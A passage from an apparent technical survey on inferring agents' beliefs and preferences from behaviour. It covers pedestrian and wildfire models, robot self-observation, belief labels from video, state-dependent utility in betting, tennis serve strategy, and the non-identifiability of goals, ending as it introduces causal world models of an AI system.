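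Editing the preferences had much larger effects than editing the beliefs. When the researchers replaced an agent's inferred preferences with the average for agents on a different kind of errand, for example food instead of classes, the probability of the new category rose by about 0.15 for known agents and 0.14 for new ones. With artificial preferences for one category only, it rose by about 0.34 and 0.33. These effects are not directly comparable with those of the belief edits, because the researchers replaced all 24 preference entries and measured the effect on four places together, whereas for the belief edit they changed at most four entries and measured the effect on one place.

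#### What an edit can test

Editing a model's estimate of an agent's belief shows how the model's prediction depends on that estimate, but not what the agent would do if its belief really changed. Koh and colleagues warn that edits mean little when a model infers the concepts inaccurately. That is a concern here because the belief head has an F1 of 33.3%.

It may not even be clear what an edit has changed. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that an output trained to predict a concept can still carry other information. The entry for the canteen could also reflect how much the agent likes exercise, if that helps the model predict goals. Changing the entry would then alter more than the inferred belief. Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that penalises each output for carrying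 information beyond its concept.

Correcting a mistaken estimate of the agent's belief can also make the predicted goal less accurate. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study models in which some information bypasses the labelled concepts, as the current path does in the pedestrian model. Suppose the belief head usually gives the canteen a 0.6 probability of being open when the agent thinks it is closed. The goal predictor may have learned that 0.6, combined with a certain kind of path, means the agent is going to the café. Correcting the 0.6 to 0 gives the goal predictor a combination absent from its training, so it may do worse. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large, even in models that come as close as one likes to meeting two conditions that earlier work had proposed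 as safeguards. They reduced the problem by penalising a model in training whenever correcting another concept made its predictions worse.

A useful test of the pedestrian model would be to replace all its inferred beliefs with the true ones and see whether it predicts goals better. The researchers mention running the model this way, but do not report whether its accuracy improved.

#### Comparing the edits with the simulator's choices

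Because the pedestrians are simulated, the researchers could check what an agent would do with different beliefs or preferences. Halfway along a path, they edited the beliefs or preferences the model had inferred and recorded the model's new top choice. Separately, they gave the simulated agent the same mental state and had it choose a goal again.

After belief edits, the model's choice matched the simulator's only 8% to 9% of the time, and the simulator's choice was among the model's top five 35% to 37% of the time. Both figures are low, given that the simulated agent was choosing among just three places. But the model had to infer what kind of place the agent wanted from only half a path, and the top-five figure was still better than chance. Preference edits did about equally well. When the researchers trained the model on agents with many false beliefs, however, preference edits produced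 exact matches 18% to 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 8% for belief edits.

In the original setting with few false beliefs, marking the goal as closed raised its predicted probability by 0.001 to 0.002, whereas the main test found a small fall. This check was not limited to the agents' favourite places and used more training runs, which may explain the difference. Either way, the fall does not seem to hold generally.

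### Recovery with labels, not from behaviour alone

The researchers claim only that a model can recover beliefs and preferences to some extent when it has labels to learn from, not that beliefs are identifiable from behaviour.

The canteen example shows why that would be a much stronger claim. An agent that likes the canteen but always believes it is closed will go to the café on 60% of its food trips and to each of the other two places on 20%. An agent that knows the canteen is open but never wants to eat there could have the same habits, and if neither agent's beliefs ever change, we couldn't distinguish the two however many trips we observed.

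Two features of the simulation help the model get around this. The same agent makes trips under different belief patterns while its preferences stay fixed, so a change in its habits is a sign that its beliefs have changed. The model also learns from the labels which false beliefs tend to occur together. An observer of real people would have no such labels and could not assume that those people's preferences stay fixed.

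*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* tries to infer the beliefs of people who faced wildfires without using labels. It infers six beliefs, such as whether residents thought their home was in danger, from what the residents observed and did. Swapping the meanings of "believes" and "does not believe" for a hidden variable can leave the model's fit to behaviour unchanged, which creates a further ambiguity. The researchers resolve this with a language model's representation of the belief written out in words. They then compare the inferred beliefs with ratings that the residents gave in surveys after the fires. For most of the six beliefs, the model's ranking of the residents agreed with the surveys much better than other methods' rankings did. However, the residents were recalling what they had believed, so their ratings may differ from the beliefs that guided their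 decisions at the time.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* suggests using public announcements as indirect evidence of pedestrians' beliefs. If people change their routes only after hearing that a service has been disrupted, the change probably reflects a new belief rather than a new preference. The researchers expect this evidence to be noisy for any one person, but think it may be good enough to train a belief head when combined across many people.

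## Belief prediction when the other agent's beliefs cannot be read

ToMnet learned from reports that its agents produced at every step, and the pedestrian models learned from the simulator's records. An observer of people, or of a robot that someone else built, has neither. Researchers have tried four other sources of training signal, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Source of the training signal | What has to be true |
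|---|---|
| The observer's own beliefs, recorded while it does the same task | The other agent forms beliefs and acts on them much as the observer does |
| The beliefs of training partners in a shared game | Later partners resemble the training partners |
| People's judgements of what someone on film believes | The judgements are correct |
| The agent's actions, with its beliefs as hidden variables | The beliefs that best explain the actions are the real ones |

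### Learning from the robot's own beliefs

In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, Bianco and Ognibene (2022) produced belief labels from a simulated robot's own memory, which it can read, unlike another agent's. The robot searches for a target in an 11 by 11 maze. It knows where it is and where the walls are, but it sees the target only within a 5 by 5 window. It keeps a belief state over the target's possible locations, updates it by Bayes' rule, and uses it to plan its moves.

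A separate network predicts the walker's target, next action and next position from up to five past steps. One version also has a belief head, which is trained on the belief states that the robot recorded during its own searches. When the robot watches another agent, it has no labels for that agent, and the network applies what it learned from the robot's own data.

These labels have an advantage over ToMnet's because they contain the belief state that the robot uses to choose its moves, whereas the reports of ToMnet's agents had no effect on how those agents moved.

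Suppose the maze has 100 open squares and the robot has seen 40 of them without finding the target. Its belief state assigns a probability of zero to each of those 40 squares, and 1/60 to each of the others if it began with no idea where the target was. The maze also contains three distractor objects. If one of them is on a square the robot has seen, the label shows that the robot has ruled it out. A network trained without belief labels has to learn this from the object the robot ends up at.

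The belief head raised the accuracy of target prediction by 1.9 percentage points with 25 training maps and 30 walks on each. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* reports the same gain, probably from the same experiment. The belief head lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with five maps and raised it by 0.8 points with 300. Bianco and Ognibene suggest that learning to predict beliefs mainly keeps the network from overfitting, which matters less when data are plentiful.

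The belief head helped more when the walker could see all three distractors but not the target. With 15 maps, it raised accuracy in these cases from 51.1% to 58.2%, but with 300 maps the network without the head did slightly better. The largest gain, from 43.8% to 56.7%, came when the walker could see the target but a distractor lay in the same direction.

Bianco and Ognibene then tested the network on agents that planned less well and took up to four times as long to find the target. The benefit appears to shrink in their results, although they describe it as similar. For the worst planners, it fell from 1.9 points to 0.8 with 25 maps, and from 1.0 to about zero with 120. They don't report how accurate the predicted beliefs were, so we can't tell whether the robot attributed the right beliefs to these agents.

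People differ from the robot in memory as well as in how well they plan. Someone who forgets which rooms she has searched may go back and search one again. The robot never forgets, so its records contain no example of an agent that has seen a room and still thinks the target might be there. The robot would probably conclude that she was passing through on her way somewhere else.

*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) gives self-observation a more limited role. It proposes that a machine use its own thinking process to simulate others when it has no evidence about them, then improve its model as it watches and interacts with them.

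Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) tried a similar method in *Artificial Empathy*. Their observer starts with a network that learned to collect food in a 15 by 15 grid. It adjusts this network to explain another agent's movements, with a penalty for changing the weights too much. The other agent was heading for the lower-left edge of the grid, while a decoy moved at random. After 35 episodes, the adjusted network played the other agent's game far better than a random walker and almost as well as the agent itself.

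An observer can therefore use itself as a starting point and still learn that another agent wants something different. But in this experiment the observer inferred a policy rather than beliefs, and the agents could see the whole grid, so they had no reason to be wrong about where things were. The two agents also had the same kind of network, and Kuhn and colleagues have not tested how well the method works on agents built differently.

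### Rewarding agents for predicting each other's beliefs

Oguntola and colleagues, whose agents make decisions through stated beliefs, also rewarded agents for predicting what the others would state. Each agent outputs its own beliefs and a guess about every agent's. Its total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell\big(B_i, b^{(i)}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of agents, $b^{(i)}$ is what agent $i$ states, $B_i$ is the guess, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\lambda$ sets how much the error matters. Because the error affects the reward, agents learn to seek out situations in which the others' beliefs are easy to predict, for instance by keeping the others in view.

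This method needs other agents' beliefs only during training, because calculating the reward requires $b^{(i)}$. After training, the agents can act without access to anyone else's beliefs, so in principle they could play with unfamiliar agents or people.

The test was again the game in which two agents hide from an adversary which of two landmarks is the target. These "good" agents earn more when they are close to the target and the adversary is far from it. All the agents in this comparison had stated beliefs:

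| Who was rewarded for predicting beliefs | Good agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the extra reward did better. The good agents sometimes swapped landmarks, and the adversary moved more decisively. The results are averages over five training runs in one simple game. They measure success in the game, not how accurately the agents predicted each other's beliefs.

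The extra reward could also have helped for a reason that has little to do with understanding the adversary. If the agents state probabilities and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, even a perfect guess has some error when the adversary's belief is uncertain. The error is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when the adversary gives each landmark a probability of 0.5, but it can be zero when the adversary is certain, even of the wrong landmark. The good agents therefore gain from making the adversary confident, and because the game also rewards them for keeping it away from the target, they gain most when it is confident of the wrong landmark.

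Agents that train together may also learn habits that agents trained separately don't share. Suppose the adversary always pauses when it is unsure. The good agents could learn to treat a pause as a sign of uncertainty, and would then misjudge a new opponent that pauses for some other reason. Oguntola and colleagues did not report a test with new partners.

More recent work has used signals that are easier to obtain. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses labels from the game for players' intentions, such as picking up an onion, instead of their beliefs. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards language models for influencing other players. In Werewolf, a model on the good side earns this reward when others follow its lead in voting out a wolf. Votes are public, so the reward doesn't require access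 to anyone's beliefs. But a vote is an unreliable sign of belief, since a wolf might vote against another wolf to look innocent.

In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built agents that keep separate models of their own and others' beliefs, and infer the others' beliefs from behaviour alone. These agents cooperated better than agents without such models, avoiding collisions and duplicating less work. The approach resembles inverse planning, so it depends on a good model of how the others plan.

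### Asking people to label beliefs on film

Human observers can also supply the labels. For *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2021) filmed 12 people in unscripted scenes, from across the room and through glasses the participants wore. Seven volunteers watched the footage and marked when each person became aware of an object, lost track of it or noticed a change in it. They also marked what each person thought the other believed, and at least one expert checked their work. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect labels are impossible because beliefs are inherently ambiguous.

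In *BOSS*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2022) asked participants to report their beliefs aloud. Two people stood at separate tables, and one received a task, such as circling words on a magazine cover. Using only gestures, that person had to get the other to pick the right tool, here a marker. Both wore noise-cancelling headphones that played white noise, so each could name the object they had in mind without the other hearing. Annotators used recordings of what they said to label every video frame. People take time to speak, so the labels can lag behind the beliefs. At 30 frames per second, a half-second delay mislabels 15 frames each time someone changes their mind, and a typical video has only about 250 frames.

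In *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network called MToMnet on both datasets. A shared part of the network processes the scene, and a separate part for each person processes that person's gaze and posture. The best version also combines the information it has stored about the two people. On the tool-choosing videos, it picked the right object out of 27 in 72.9% of frames, compared with 65.3% for a version that keeps that information separate.

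Duan and colleagues' networks reached only 24.2% after five training passes through the data. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained the same designs for 300 passes, the best one reached 61.1%, so much of the apparent progress came from longer training.

It is also unclear how much the network learned from people's behaviour. With only the video and the locations of the objects, it reached 73.6%, slightly more than when it also had gaze and posture. Without the object locations, it reached about 48%, whether or not it had gaze and posture. The video still showed people's gestures, but the network may have relied largely on which objects were on the tables. For example, if one table has a magazine on it and the other has a marker, the marker is a good guess before anyone moves.

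The results for false beliefs are weaker than they look. On the videos from Fan and colleagues, the best versions correctly classified up to 78% of cases involving a first-order false belief, compared with 49% for the version that keeps people separate. But a program that always answered "no change" would score 97%, because that was the right answer in 100 of the 103 test cases. False beliefs usually arise when something changes and a person doesn't notice, so the person's belief stays the same. "No change" was also the right answer in all 24 cases where someone was wrong about what the other person believed.

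Even a perfect score would only show that the network's predictions matched the annotators' labels. Suppose the annotators mark a belief as updated whenever someone looks at an object that has moved, but people fail to notice the change one time in five. A network that reproduced every label would be wrong in those cases, and a test using the same annotators' labels would not reveal the errors. Spoken reports reduce this problem, but they capture only what a person has in mind at that moment. A participant who names the marker may have false beliefs about other objects that she has no reason to mention.

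### Beliefs as hidden variables that explain actions

The wildfire model in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* uses no belief labels. In its data, residents receive cues, such as an official warning or the sight of embers, and respond by carrying on as before, looking for more information, preparing and waiting, or acting at once. In the end, they evacuate or stay. The model treats six beliefs as hidden variables, each of which a resident either holds or does not. It predicts actions from these beliefs alone, so the cues can affect its predictions only through them.

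At each step $t$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(b_t\mid o_t,a_t)}\big[\log p(a_t\mid b_t)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(b_t\mid o_t,a_t)\,\|\,p(b_t\mid b_{t-1},o_t)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the model's estimate of the beliefs $b_t$, given the news $o_t$ and the resident's action $a_t$. The first term is higher when the estimated beliefs make the action more probable. The second penalises estimates that differ from what the model would predict from the earlier beliefs and the news. When the researchers dropped this objective and trained the model only to predict actions, its accuracy on the four responses fell from 84.4% to 47.9%.

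But beliefs that explain the actions well can still be wrong. The researchers weakened and then removed the anchor that ties each variable to its meaning, which comes from a language model, and compared the inferred beliefs with the residents' own ratings:

| Anchor | Correlation with ratings, across the six beliefs | Accuracy on the four responses | Accuracy on evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.18 to 0.41 | 84.4% | 91.6% |
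| Weakened | −0.26 to 0.40 | 86.8% | 84.7% |
| Removed | −0.34 to −0.23 | 87.0% | 85.6% |

Without the anchor, the model inferred all six beliefs in reverse. For example, the more strongly residents had believed that their home was in danger, the less likely the model was to attribute that belief to them. It still predicted their immediate responses slightly better than it had with the anchor. It predicted evacuation less well, but an accuracy of 85.6% would hardly suggest that every belief was reversed. Checking which beliefs occur together would not reveal the problem either, because reversing two beliefs leaves the correlation between them unchanged.

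Hidden beliefs can also be swapped with each other. For example, "I might become injured" and "I might die" are likely to follow from the same news and lead to the same actions. If nothing tied the six variables to particular beliefs, reversing any of them or changing their order would leave the model's predictions the same, so there would be $2^6 \times 6! = 46{,}080$ equivalent versions of the model.

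The anchor therefore partly replaces labels, and it depends on the wording of the prompts. The researchers normally write these in the first person, as if the language model were the resident. When they switched to the third person, the correlation for "I might become injured" fell from 0.30 to 0.10, while accuracy on the four responses stayed at 84.4%. People often underestimate their own risk, and the researchers think first-person prompts capture this bias better.

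The method looks more accurate on three sets of short stories where the correct beliefs are known. Averaged over the five language models tested on each set, it correctly predicted 92% to 95% of beliefs and 89% to 98% of actions. Across the 15 combinations of story set and language model, it was best or tied for best at predicting actions in 12, but beliefs in only 8. Each story involves just one or two beliefs, which leaves less room for the ambiguities in the wildfire data.

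Another test changed the inferred beliefs but not the news. Reversing every high-confidence belief, by setting probabilities below 0.2 to 1 and those above 0.8 to 0, changed the predicted immediate response in 65% of cases and the evacuation prediction in 16%. Reversing beliefs with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 changed the predicted immediate response in only 16% of cases, partly because these edits were smaller.

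These effects are much larger than those of the belief edits in the pedestrian model, as expected, since this model predicts actions only from beliefs. They show that the model uses its hidden variables, but not that those variables match what residents believed. The version with all six beliefs reversed also predicts actions from its beliefs, so editing them would probably change its predictions about as much.

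Doering and colleagues propose another way to give unlabelled variables a meaning. They would train the "belief" layer of their pedestrian model to predict observable features of the environment. But if those features describe the environment as it is, the layer will learn the true state of the world. To represent a false belief, the layer would have to predict the environment as the pedestrian last saw it.

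## Separating beliefs from desires in bets and tennis serves

The wildfire model could explain people's actions with every belief reversed. A similar ambiguity arises in something as simple as a bet. Suppose a woman will gain $x$ dollars if it rains tomorrow and lose $y$ dollars if it stays dry. She gives rain a probability of $p$, and a dollar is worth $u_r$ to her in the rain and $u_d$ in dry weather. She accepts the bet when

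$$p\,u_r\,x > (1-p)\,u_d\,y,$$

that is, when $y/x$ is below

$$\frac{p\,u_r}{(1-p)\,u_d}.$$

An observer can work out this ratio by offering her many bets, but nothing more. If she gives rain a probability of 0.6 and values money equally in both kinds of weather, the ratio is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. If she gives rain a probability of only 0.3, but a dollar is worth 3.5 times as much to her in the rain because she will need a taxi, the ratio is $(0.3 \times 3.5)/0.7 = 1.5$. In both cases she will risk up to \$1.50 on rain for each dollar she stands to win, so she makes the same choice on every such bet.

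Watching her learn doesn't help either. A forecast that doubles the odds of rain raises the ratio to 3 in both cases.

### State-dependent utility

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs with bets in the 1920s. He saw that people may care about the event they are betting on, so he began with events they don't care about in themselves. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities (how much a person values each outcome) from choices alone, provided the choices satisfy certain axioms. If someone would rather win \$100 on rain than \$100 on a coin landing heads, then under Savage's theory she thinks rain is more likely than heads.

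This works only if the prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. Savage's axioms require people to rank prizes in the same order in every state of the world. But the woman who needs a taxi satisfies this requirement, since she prefers more money to less in any weather. Savage's theorem gives her a unique probability of 0.6 only because it is restricted to utilities that don't vary with the state. Economists call utilities that do vary state-dependent.

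*State-Dependent Utilities* describes the problem as a choice of which prizes to treat as constant in value. Suppose, for example, that a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader's bets in dollars suggest that he thinks the two rates equally likely. A yen is worth 1.5 times as many dollars at the first rate as at the second, so his bets in yen will suggest that he gives the first rate a probability of 0.6. Neither set of bets shows which currency has the same value to him at both rates.

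The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example was a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man can bet \$100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He may prefer to bet on her survival even if he gives her a 50% chance, because the money would mean little to him without her. If the money would be worth a fifth as much to him after her death, he will prefer that bet whenever he gives her more than a one-in-six chance. An observer who ignored how her death would change the money's value to him would conclude that he thinks she will probably survive.

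Savage replied that the difficulty was serious, but that he was prepared to live with it until something better came along. He defended imagining any outcome in any state, even being hanged without damage to one's health. If the man could imagine enjoying \$100 just as much after his wife's death, that prize would have the same value to him whether she lived or died. But nobody could offer it to him, so an observer could never see him choose it.

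### What theorists add to the bets

Later theorists tried to measure separately how much prizes are worth in each state. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the choices a person would make under a hypothetical probability. Suppose we ask the woman how she would bet if the chance of rain were 0.5. If she needs a taxi, she will risk up to \$3.50 for each dollar, because the odds are even and only the difference in value matters. Dividing her original ratio by this one gives her odds of rain, $1.5/3.5 \approx 0.43$, which correspond to a probability of 0.3. If she values money equally in both kinds of weather, she will risk only \$1, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.6.

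*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, so it does not guarantee a unique answer. The hypothetical choices are also bets, so they too reveal only a ratio. The observer also has to trust that the woman really imagined a 0.5 chance of rain.

The same paper finds that the approach in Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980) can be developed to give a unique answer. A 2016 note with the same title generalises their result using imaginary lotteries that determine both the state and the prize. Suppose one lottery offers even chances of rain with \$1 and dry weather with nothing, and another offers even chances of rain with nothing and dry weather with \$3.50. If the woman is indifferent between them, a dollar is worth 3.5 times as much to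 her in the rain as in dry weather.

*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* also shows that these probabilities can differ from the standard ones even when a person's choices pass the usual tests for state-independence. So the standard method may give the wrong belief without any sign of a problem in the bets. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler instead offer economic reasons for choosing one of the many probabilities that fit the person's choices.

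An observer can't watch anyone choose between lotteries that control the weather, so the extra information has to come from asking people what they would prefer. A real experiment could help if the observer can change what someone wants without changing what she believes. For example, the observer could give the woman a free taxi ride. If she valued money more in the rain only because she needed a taxi, her ratio should fall from 1.5 to 0.43. But if it stays at 1.5, she may still have another reason to value money more when it rains.

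### Longer sequences of choices

Choices over time also depend on how much an agent cares about the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent's policy as the result of three things:

$$\pi = f(\gamma, r, T).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, $r$ is its reward for each action in each situation, and $T$ is its belief about what each action will lead to. Identifying them from the policy would mean inverting $f$, but many combinations of the three produce the same policy. With ten situations and two actions, the policy has only ten independent probabilities, while $r$ has 20 values, $T$ has 180 independent probabilities, and $\gamma$ is one more unknown.

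One set of rewards fits any behaviour at all:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Suppose the hungry student reaches the corner of the building and goes on with probability 0.8 or turns back with probability 0.2. His rewards are then $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for going on and $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for turning back. In the survey's version of the noisily rational model, with the noise set to a standard level, the value of a situation is

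$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}.$$

If every later situation is worth zero, this one is worth $\log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0$, so a value of zero everywhere solves the equation. The student therefore has no reason to think ahead, and the model returns his original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. These stay the same whatever he believes about the trucks, because in this model he likes the steps themselves.

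This explanation gives bad predictions when the situation changes. If the university knocked down the building, a student who wanted Mexican food could see from his door whether the truck was there. One who just liked his usual steps would still take the long way round. The trivial reward belongs to a larger family:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The agent receives an extra $h(s')$ for reaching a situation and loses it when it leaves. These gains and losses cancel over time, so they don't affect the agent's behaviour for a given $T$, but they can affect it if $T$ changes. Some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward that fits, so an observer may not always need to find the right one.

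Economists often separate beliefs from desires by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This helps to identify what people want, but it rules out false beliefs. To identify beliefs, an observer can instead treat the goal as known.

### What tennis servers believe about their serves

Tennis players presumably want to win, and the rules define winning. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used this to estimate what top players believe about their serves. Their data came from the Match Charting Project, whose volunteers record whether each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body. They focused on ten pairings of six former world number ones, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, each with 1,050 to 2,372 hard-court serves.

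A server gets a second try if the first serve misses. The same player serves throughout a "service game", which ends when someone has won at least four points and leads by two. For each direction, the researchers estimated how likely a serve was to go in, and how likely the server was to win the point if it did. They first estimated these probabilities directly from the results, then estimated the "subjective" probabilities that would make the player's choices of direction nearly optimal.

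Suppose a server cares only about winning the point with the current serve. Serves to the left go in 60% of the time and win 75% of the points when they do, so they succeed 45% of the time. Serves to the right go in 70% of the time and win 60% of those points, so they succeed 42% of the time. With about as much noise in his choices as was estimated for Federer serving to Djokovic, a server who knew these rates would choose left over right about 95% of the time. If he chooses each side equally often, the model implies that he thinks the two serves are about equally good.

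A tennis player's choices alone don't reveal whether he thinks each kind of serve succeeds 45% of the time or 30%. The method therefore requires his subjective probabilities to fit the results of the serves as well, so the inferred beliefs are a compromise between what would justify his choices and what actually happened.

They also depend on what the player is trying to win. Anderson and colleagues compared three goals: winning with the current serve, winning the point (allowing for a second serve), and winning the whole service game. The table shows what share of service games each set of inferred beliefs implies that the player would win:

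| Server and receiver | Actually won | Goal: this serve | Goal: this point | Goal: the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 71.5% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

If the model assumes that Nadal is trying to win the whole game, it infers that he is far too pessimistic about his serves to Federer. The goal of winning the point fits best for four of the ten pairings, winning with the current serve for three, and winning the game for one. For the other two, a model that doesn't assume any goal fits better. However, the subjective probabilities also have to fit the results, so the comparison favours goals that make the players' beliefs roughly accurate. It would be biased against the right goal if a player really were too pessimistic.

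The researchers conclude that the players serve suboptimally, mainly because of false beliefs. Using probabilities estimated from the results, they calculated that choosing serve directions better would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 92%, and Federer's from 82% to 88%. A player with accurate beliefs who thought only about the current point would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game, so poor planning can't explain much of the loss.

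#### Are the beliefs really false?

Other researchers have found much less evidence of mistakes. A player who serves optimally in several directions should win equally often with each, since otherwise they should switch to the better one. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit this prediction very closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results largely to "muscle memory", the effect of recent serves on the next one. They found unequal win rates in nine of their ten pairings when they allowed for this effect, but in only two when they didn't. So the evidence for false beliefs depends heavily on how researchers model the effect of earlier serves.

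The calculated gains may also be too large, because a strategy based on estimated differences between serves will exploit some that are only noise. The researchers tested their strategies on 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities and still found gains. But these variations were centred on the original estimates, so the test can't fully correct for that noise. Choosing the strategy using some matches and testing it on others would be more convincing.

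A reviewer suggested that players may know things the data don't show, such as how tired they are. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies win more often on average despite using less information than the players have. If the estimates are right, this is a good reason to think the players could do better, but it doesn't show what the players believe. A player with a sore shoulder may avoid a serve that usually works well because he correctly expects it to fail that day.

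Players may also vary their serves to stop the receiver from adapting. The researchers don't recommend that players adopt their strategies, and they acknowledge that receivers would eventually adjust to them. If Nadal avoids overusing his best serve because he wants it to keep working next month, his beliefs may be accurate. The model doesn't include that goal, so it could misclassify his caution as a false belief.

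Asking players what they believe doesn't settle the matter either. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players where they thought it was best to aim, and marked the spots on the court. The players then hit 567 serves. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, target area and first or second serve, the stated target was closer to the lines than the centre of the actual serves. The actual centres were also much closer to the calculated optimum than the stated targets were. Perhaps the players' actions reflected better beliefs than their statements did, but they may have missed their targets in a consistent direction. The same uncertainty affects data from real matches, where a serve to the body may have been aimed to the left and missed.

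### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

The tennis study assumes that players choose sensibly given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show what happens without this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $F$ that turns it into a policy, $F(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all of the agent's biases, and would also include its false beliefs.

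Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let $F$ produce $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Even an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation therefore can't rule out any goal. Nadal's serves, for instance, are compatible with each of these accounts:

- He wants nothing, and would serve the same way whatever he wanted.
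- He is perfectly rational, and wants only to serve in exactly the directions he does.
- He wants to avoid serving in those directions, and always does what he wants least.

All three seem absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity $K$ of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair $(F,R)$ that fits can produce the policy with a little extra code, which runs the planner on the reward. Likewise, a little extra code can turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs. So for some small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$,

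$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(F,R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

An absurd pair is therefore never much more complex than the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be simpler, because a realistic pair has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little complexity, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether Nadal wants to win and is fairly good at it, or wants to lose and is very bad at it. This argument is only partly formal, because the size of the constants depends on the programming language, and the realistic pair could be the shortest in some languages.

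#### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that the same argument could be made against physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. Someone could instead propose a "law" that produces the whole history of the universe whatever the starting conditions were. The shortest program for that law might well contain the ordinary laws and starting conditions. It would then be about as simple as the ordinary theory, but we could still learn the real laws by looking at how the program works. Similarly, if the shortest program for Nadal's serves works by comparing his chances of winning, we can reasonably say that he wants to win, even if someone calls the whole program a habit. However, the shortest program might not work like that, and there is no general method for finding it.

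Another reply is that behaviour that looks irrational may be the best an agent can do with limited time and memory, or may have been sensible in the environment where its ancestors evolved. This would restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this approach is extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. They also mention work that learns the planner from examples, assuming it is close to noisily rational.

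They propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about an agent's goals or planning that observation alone can't justify. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Dennett's intentional stance includes some too, because the observer starts from what the agent ought to believe and want. An observer could also examine the agent's internal states, but would still need a way to decide which represent goals and which represent beliefs.

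In tennis, the assumption that players want to win rules out all three absurd accounts. But a player could still know exactly how well each serve works and choose badly out of habit. One test would be to show Nadal his own statistics. If false beliefs were the cause and he trusted the figures, he should change how he serves, whereas a habit would probably persist.

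## A medical AI whose behaviour fits two different world models

An observer who knows what an agent wants, and that it plans perfectly, may still be unable to work out what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this for an AI system that is assumed to always take the action it expects to work best and to have learned exactly what its actions do in its training environment. They calculate how much uncertainty can remain over what the AI believes about a changed environment.

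### Causal models, interventions and grounding

Bellot and colleagues describe the AI's world model as a causal model, which consists of variables and a rule for each variable that determines its value from its causes. Some causes may be hidden. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable, for instance with a fixed value, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

Seeing a value and forcing it can call for different predictions. A barometer's needle and the weather both depend on air pressure, so someone who sees the needle drop should expect rain, but not someone who pushes it down with a finger. A record of needle positions and rainfall doesn't show this difference, because it could look the same if the needle caused the rain.

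A belief is any probability that follows from the AI's world model, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work. As with Dennett's intentional stance, the world model only has to fit the AI's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues make no claim about how the AI works inside.

An AI is "grounded" in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for everything that could follow from each of its actions there:

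$$\hat P_d(v) = P_d(v) \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

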